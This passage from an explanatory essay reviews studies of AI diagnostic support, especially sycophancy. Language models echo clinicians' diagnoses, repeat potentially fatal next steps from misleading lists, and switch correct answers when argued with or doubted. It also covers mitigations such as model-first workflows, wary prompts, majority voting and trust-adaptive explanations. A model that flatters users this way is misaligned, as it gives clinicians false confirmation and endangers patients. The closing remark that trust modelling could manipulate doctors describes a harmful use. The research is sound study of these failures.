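Providing evidence seems to add little time to each decision. In the income experiment, people who could request evidence took about ten seconds longer per estimate than those who had only a recommendation, and the house-price experiment found no detectable difference. But ten extra seconds on each of 100 X-rays would add about 17 minutes to a radiologist's work. The trauma clinicians were no slower with either kind of AI support, but they were working under time pressure. Miller considers evaluative AI less suitable for frequent decisions, as well as hurried and low-stakes ones, and much hospital work consists of frequent decisions.

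Effort may be a bigger obstacle than time. Miller expects people to choose designs that take less effort, even if they make worse decisions as a result. Participants in the income experiment didn't report a heavier mental load with evidence than without it, but this may be because over a third of those who had to ask for the evidence didn't always look at both sides. Prudence was popular with an audience that only had to imagine using her, but tired users at the end of a night shift may like her less.

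Evidence also comes from the same fallible model that would have made the recommendation. In the worked example, suppose that at a new hospital 50% of people without the disease have the first finding, instead of 20%. The fraction falls from 3 to 1.2 and the probability of disease from 31% to 15%, but a system that learned from the old hospital's patients would still show strong evidence. The model can also choose the wrong hypotheses. If a tool for skin lesions filters out the right diagnosis, the doctor is in the same position as the radiologists whose list of five diseases left out the correct one.

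Experts can recognise some misleading evidence that lay people can't. A dermatologist knows to disregard hair, while people judging houses had no particular reason to doubt the evidence for a medium price. Experts can correct separate pieces of evidence in this way more easily than a bare recommendation, but only if they can tell which piece is wrong.

The more accurate an AI is, the more people lose when its recommendation is hidden. If the house-price AI had been right 95% of the time and people had followed it at the same rates as before, those shown recommendations would have been right about 79% of the time and those shown evidence on every price about 74%, both far below the AI's own accuracy.

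This trade-off is hard to avoid. If the evidence is complete enough for users to work out the AI's answer, they can benefit from its accuracy but also adopt its mistakes, as they did with the deceptive evidence. Evidence that leaves the answer unclear reduces this risk, but users then gain less from a model that may be more accurate than they are.

One compromise that Miller suggests is to let the expert explore the evidence and choose an answer, then show the system's answer only if the two differ by more than a set amount. This is close to the delayed recommendations that he criticises elsewhere, but the expert would see no recommendation when the difference was small. The threshold could also be lower where a mistake would be more serious, such as when a mole might be a melanoma.

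## When support only confirms the expert's mistake

A system that starts from the expert's hypothesis needs that hypothesis as input, and the input can change its output. In the invented case, the doctor enters pneumonia along with the symptoms. A language model then emphasizes the fever and the phlegm and ranks pneumonia first in its own list. The doctor takes the list for a second opinion, feels surer and doesn't order the CT scan. The designers meant the explanation to support the doctor's reasoning, but it only confirms the doctor's hypothesis. Every finding in the text is true, but if the man has a clot, the doctor misses it.

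### What the model's agreement is worth

In an earlier example, a doctor and an AI chose between two possible answers in each case. Each was right 80% of the time, and their errors were independent. When they agreed, the doctor's chance of being right rose from 80% to 94%. Now suppose the AI sees the doctor's answer first and adopts it in half of the cases where it would otherwise have disagreed.

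| | Model hasn't seen the doctor's answer | Model adopts it in half of disagreements | Model always adopts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 72% | 80% |
| Both wrong | 4% | 12% | 20% |
| They disagree | 32% | 16% | 0% |
| Chance the doctor is right when they agree | 94% | 86% | 80% |
| Share of the doctor's errors that the model disputes | 80% | 40% | 0% |

The model now agrees with the doctor more often, and its agreement is weaker evidence that the doctor is right. A doctor who doesn't know that the model sometimes echoes their judgment will still treat its agreement as 94% reliable. The model also disputes only half as many of the doctor's errors as before.

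Some deference to the expert is reasonable. *BASIL* (2025), a method for measuring sycophancy (the tendency of language models to agree with their users), treats the user's stated belief as evidence the model can use. A doctor who has examined the patient may know something that the written case leaves out, so a model that moves towards the doctor's diagnosis may give a better answer. But that answer already includes the doctor's opinion, so a doctor who treats the answer as independent support is counting their own opinion twice.

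An AI can echo a user's view through the evidence it presents as well as through its verdicts. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that even a perfectly rational person grows steadily more confident in their current hypothesis when they receive examples chosen to fit it and believe those examples are a fair sample. Averaged over many such people, though, beliefs come no closer to the truth.

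In a test of this idea, 557 online participants had to work out the rule behind the sequence 2, 4, 6, which was that all three numbers are even. Participants stated a guess, and a chatbot showed them another sequence. If someone guessed "increases by 2", a chatbot instructed to confirm the guess might show 8, 10, 12, while one instructed to contradict it might show 2, 8, 14.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule |
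|---|---|
| At random, ignoring the guess | 29.5% |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% |
| No instructions about choosing (ordinary GPT-5.1) | 5.9% |

The ordinary chatbot inflated confidence about as much as chatbots instructed to be sycophantic. The confirming sequences all fit the rule, just as the fever and the phlegm are real signs of pneumonia. Sequences that contradicted the guess also seem to have helped less than random sequences, which ignored it. But the random group had the most dropouts, which may have made its result look better than it was.

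### How clinicians steer language models

Doctors' views change what models produce. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 physicians diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the model's analysis first. The other group wrote down three diagnoses and pasted them into the model with the case. The model had instructions to analyse the case independently.

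In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the model was given them beforehand, and 3% of the time when it wasn't. The figure was only 3% even though the physicians in that group had seen the model's list before they wrote their own.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested this on a larger scale. They ran 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine* through 21 variants of eight language models. Many of the variants differed only in how much reasoning the model did before answering. Each variant analysed each case 20 times without a list, 20 times with an expert's list of diagnoses and next steps, and 20 times with a misleading list. Whenever they included a list, they instructed the model not to mimic the clinician.

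The researchers also reused 92 answers that 28 clinicians had given in the trial by Everett and colleagues, and ran them through GPT-4o only. In 25 of the 92, the clinician had missed the right diagnosis. The table uses the other 67 and shows how often a model's answer shared at least three items with the clinician's.

| | Published cases, model alone | Published cases, after expert's list | Real answers, model alone | Real answers, after clinician's list |
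|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | 65.8% | 93.5% | 8.3% | 79.4% |
| Next steps | 20.3% | 53.8% | 12.6% | 75.2% |

For the published cases, the expert's list raised the share of answers that included the right diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points on average, and every variant improved. The misleading list lowered it by 5.4 points on average. GPT-4o's share fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's barely fell.

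The gain of 20.4 points overstates how much the model would help a doctor. It came when the expert's list already contained the right diagnosis, so a model could improve by copying the list, and the doctor would gain little from seeing the diagnosis again. The loss of 5.4 points came when the clinician had missed the diagnosis, which is when a second opinion matters most.

The researchers made the list misleading by deleting the correct diagnosis, without adding any argument against it. Models given this list then left out the correct diagnosis more often, much as radiologists did when they saw a list without melanoma.

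The misleading lists also contained next steps that an inexperienced clinician might propose, and physicians rated how much harm each could do. Of the steps they considered potentially fatal, 77.8% appeared in at least one of GPT-4o's 20 answers, compared with 11.1% for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting. Clinicians have a harder time noticing these copied items than open agreement from a chatbot, because the model presents the items as its own analysis.

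### Models under argument and doubt

Clinicians may also argue with a model after it has answered. Lopez and colleagues had each model choose a final diagnosis, then gave it a clinician's argument for a different one. The argument supported the right diagnosis if the model was wrong, and a plausible wrong one if the model was right.

The last column of the table is calculated from their results, assuming that either the clinician or the model is right and that the two are equally likely to be right before the argument.

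| Model | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong | Chance the clinician is right if the model switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% | 51% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 65% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26.3–27.5% | 5.6–7.3% | about 80% |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% | 64% |

GPT-4o switched its answer almost every time a clinician argued against it, so persuading it is practically no evidence that the clinician is right. GPT-5 with reasoning switched more selectively, but it also rejected nearly three quarters of the correct arguments. When it keeps its answer, the clinician still has about a 44% chance of being right. A model that resists bad arguments may simply resist most arguments, including correct ones.

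Clinicians' reasons affected the models differently. When GPT-5 without reasoning had the right diagnosis, it switched to the wrong one in 45.7% of cases if the clinician gave reasons and in 16.5% if the clinician only named a diagnosis. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 42.9% with reasons and 73.9% without. So clinicians can't avoid steering a model just by withholding their reasons.

An expert's doubt alone can make a model change its answer. In 2026, *A Pilot Study on Doubt Robustness of LLMs in Clinical Prediction Explanation* tested models that explained predictions of whether hospital patients would die. Researchers asked the models whether they agreed with each prediction, then questioned their answers. Models trained to follow instructions often reversed their position. Reasoning models were steadier, but their stability was still limited. The models' answers also depended heavily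 on the prediction rather than on what happened to the patient. A sceptical doctor could therefore hear a model fluently defend a prediction and then retract that defence, and learn little about the patient from either response.

### What confirmation does to people

Experts rarely correct a mistake that the AI shares. *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors* (Wies, Hauser and Brinker, 2024) reports on 109 clinicians who had to tell melanomas from harmless moles before and after seeing an AI's advice. Clinicians who were wrong at first kept their diagnosis in 160 of 359 cases (45%) when the AI was right, and in 131 of 150 (87%) when the AI was wrong too. These shared mistakes made up almost a third of the errors that remained after the advice, and measures of reliance based on how often clinicians change their diagnosis miss them.

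Clinicians would probably have kept most of their wrong answers without the AI, so it didn't necessarily cause these errors. It also gave its advice without seeing their answers. If it had instead adopted the clinician's answer in half of the disagreements, and clinicians had responded to agreement and disagreement at the same rates as before, about 77 more mistakes would have gone uncorrected. Clinicians would also have avoided about 27 errors by keeping right answers that the AI's disagreement had led them to change. The net result would have been about 50 more errors on top of the original 413.

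Agreement may also strengthen a mistaken belief. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. The researchers looked at cases where the expert was wrong both times.

When the AI's estimate was within 15 percentage points of the expert's first estimate, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.60 in the final answer and the expert's had a weight of 0.25. When the two estimates were further apart, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. Experts' average confidence was 3.87 out of 5 when the estimates were close and 3.24 when they were further apart.

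This comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, because the cases with close advice were limited to those where the AI was wrong in the same direction as the expert, and the other cases were not. Images on which people and AI agree may also look easier, which would raise confidence even without the advice.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) appears to use the same experiment to study the opposite problem, in which AI advice leads experts away from good judgements. In about 7% of cases, wrong advice overturned an estimate that had been right. Overall, experts gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own. Those with more experience, or more confidence in their unaided estimates, relied on the AI less. A ten-second timer made experts rely on the AI more, and the errors the AI caused became larger but not more frequent. In the 2024 analysis, the timer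 had weakened the preference for advice close to the experts' own estimates. Experts in a hurry may follow the AI whether or not its advice matches their own judgement.

Another experiment isolates the effect of agreement better, but its participants were lay people. In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to choose one of three diagnoses for each of eight descriptions of symptoms. A recorded AI voice then agreed with their choice or recommended another. They changed their answer in 1.2% of cases when the voice agreed and 45.7% when it disagreed. Agreement raised their confidence, while disagreement barely changed it.

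Keeping an answer that the AI supports isn't a bias in itself, and the study didn't score any answer as right. The rise in confidence is more revealing, because the researchers had decided in advance when the AI would agree, and its agreement was therefore no evidence that the participant was right. Participants couldn't know this, just as a doctor can't see that a model has copied their diagnosis. Doctors have more knowledge with which to check the advice, so the effect may differ in size for them.

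How an expert reads an explanation also matters, because even a balanced one helps little if the expert reads only the parts that agree with them. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, interviewed 12 clinicians and watched them work through complex cases while thinking aloud. When the clinicians could use language models as they liked, they mostly looked up facts and sought confirmation. They gave the model plenty of detail about the case, but skimmed its answer for a single cue that confirmed their view and moved on.

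The clinicians engaged more deeply when they wrote a referral note to an imagined specialist and used it as the prompt. They also inspected and criticised the AI's reasoning more when it was shown as a diagram. But the study was too small to show whether either change improves decisions. Referral notes also often name the suspected diagnosis, which could steer the model toward that diagnosis.

### Keeping the expert's view from the model

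One remedy is to record the expert's view but withhold it from the model until the model has answered. For models that tend to conform, Lopez and colleagues recommend a "model-first" workflow, in which clinicians get the AI's list of diagnoses before they enter any reasoning. If the clinician writes down a diagnosis before seeing the list, neither the diagnosis nor the list can influence the other.

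None of these studies tested that full arrangement on doctors. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who saw the model's independent analysis first scored 85%, those who pasted in their own answers scored 82%, and physicians without AI scored 75%. The difference between the two AI groups was not significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the group that saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, a significant difference. But they hadn't committed to an answer of their own, so the early advice may have influenced them more, which would raise their scores because the model scored 87% by itself.

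The main drawback of withholding the doctor's hypothesis from the model is that the model can't explain what bears on it, which is the point of a supportive explanation. The model also can't use anything the doctor noticed but didn't put in the record. A hospital could address this by generating two texts. The first would be the model's own list, saved before the model receives the doctor's hypothesis, and the second would give the evidence for and against that hypothesis. Lopez and colleagues warn that any system that combines the two views can echo the doctor. The second text could still do this, but the doctor could compare it with the first. With two texts, the doctor would have more to read and would have to write down a diagnosis for every case.

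Withholding the doctor's view from the model doesn't make the two opinions fully independent either. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* included 47 consultations in which the AI was wrong but the physician never saw its suggestion. The physician made the same mistake in 19 of them (40%). If that rate applied in the opening example, agreement from a model that hadn't seen the doctor's answer would raise the doctor's chance of being right to 89%, not 94%.

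### Telling the model to be wary

Hospitals can also give the model the doctor's view but prompt it not to rely on that view too heavily. Lopez and colleagues tested this on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash by adding a statement such as "I am not confident in my reasoning", describing the clinician as inexperienced, or doing both.

Without the prompts, misleading reasoning reduced GPT-5's rate of including the right diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%. All three approaches closed that gap, and none removed the benefit of expert reasoning. The share of moderately harmful steps that the models repeated in most of their answers fell from 24.2% to 1.2%. The prompts were less reliable against potentially fatal steps. GPT-5 repeated 40.7% of these at least once without the prompts, and between 37.0% and 51.9% with them.

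These prompts remove information about how sure the doctor is. If every message presents the doctor as unsure, the model can't distinguish a guess from a diagnosis based on a clear test result. A confident specialist may also object to software that describes them as inexperienced.

Another safeguard is to run the model 20 times and keep only the next steps that appear in more than half of the answers. This cut the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3% on average. It also discarded 20.5% of the expert's helpful steps, and the hospital would have to pay for 20 answers instead of one.

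### Choosing the explanation by the user's trust

In Srinivasan and Thomason's study, doctors rejected too much good advice when they distrusted the AI and accepted too much bad advice when they trusted it. To offset this, the researchers adjusted the AI's explanations to each user's trust. After each case, users learned the right answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10. If the rating was 4 or lower, the AI gave reasons for its next answer, and if it was 9 or 10, the AI gave reasons why its next answer might be wrong.

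In tests on doctors and on lay people answering science questions, arguing for the AI's answer when users' trust in it was low reduced under-reliance by 13–31%. Arguing against the answer when trust was high reduced over-reliance by 10–23%. Doctors who saw the supporting argument in every case became less accurate, so the timing mattered. These experiments used a simulated AI and only 20 doctors per group. In a further test with a real language model and 60 lay people, the approach raised accuracy from 58.4% to 67.8% when trust was low or high.

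The results come only from cases where the user and the AI initially disagreed, so they don't show what happens when both make the same mistake. When trust is high, a counter-explanation could expose a shared mistake by giving reasons against the answer, but when trust is low, a supporting explanation would probably entrench it. A system would need to account for both whether the expert already agrees with the AI and how much the expert trusts it.

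The method also needs information that hospitals rarely have. Doctors would have to rate their trust after every case, and they may not learn the right diagnosis for weeks, if ever. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from users' past interactions instead, but estimates from the best of five methods correlated at only 0.51 with the trust users reported.

High trust may also be deserved. If the AI is much more accurate than the doctor, having it argue against its own answers could lead the doctor to reject good advice. Pausing for ten seconds when trust was high also reduced over-reliance, at least on the science questions, without requiring the AI to argue against itself.

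Choosing arguments based on how much a user trusts the AI also makes the system less open. Two doctors could ask about the same patient and get opposite arguments because one trusts the AI and the other doesn't. Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling users that the system models their trust, and warn that others could use such a model to manipulate them. A company that wanted doctors to accept more of its recommendations could use only the half of the method that argues for the AI's answer.
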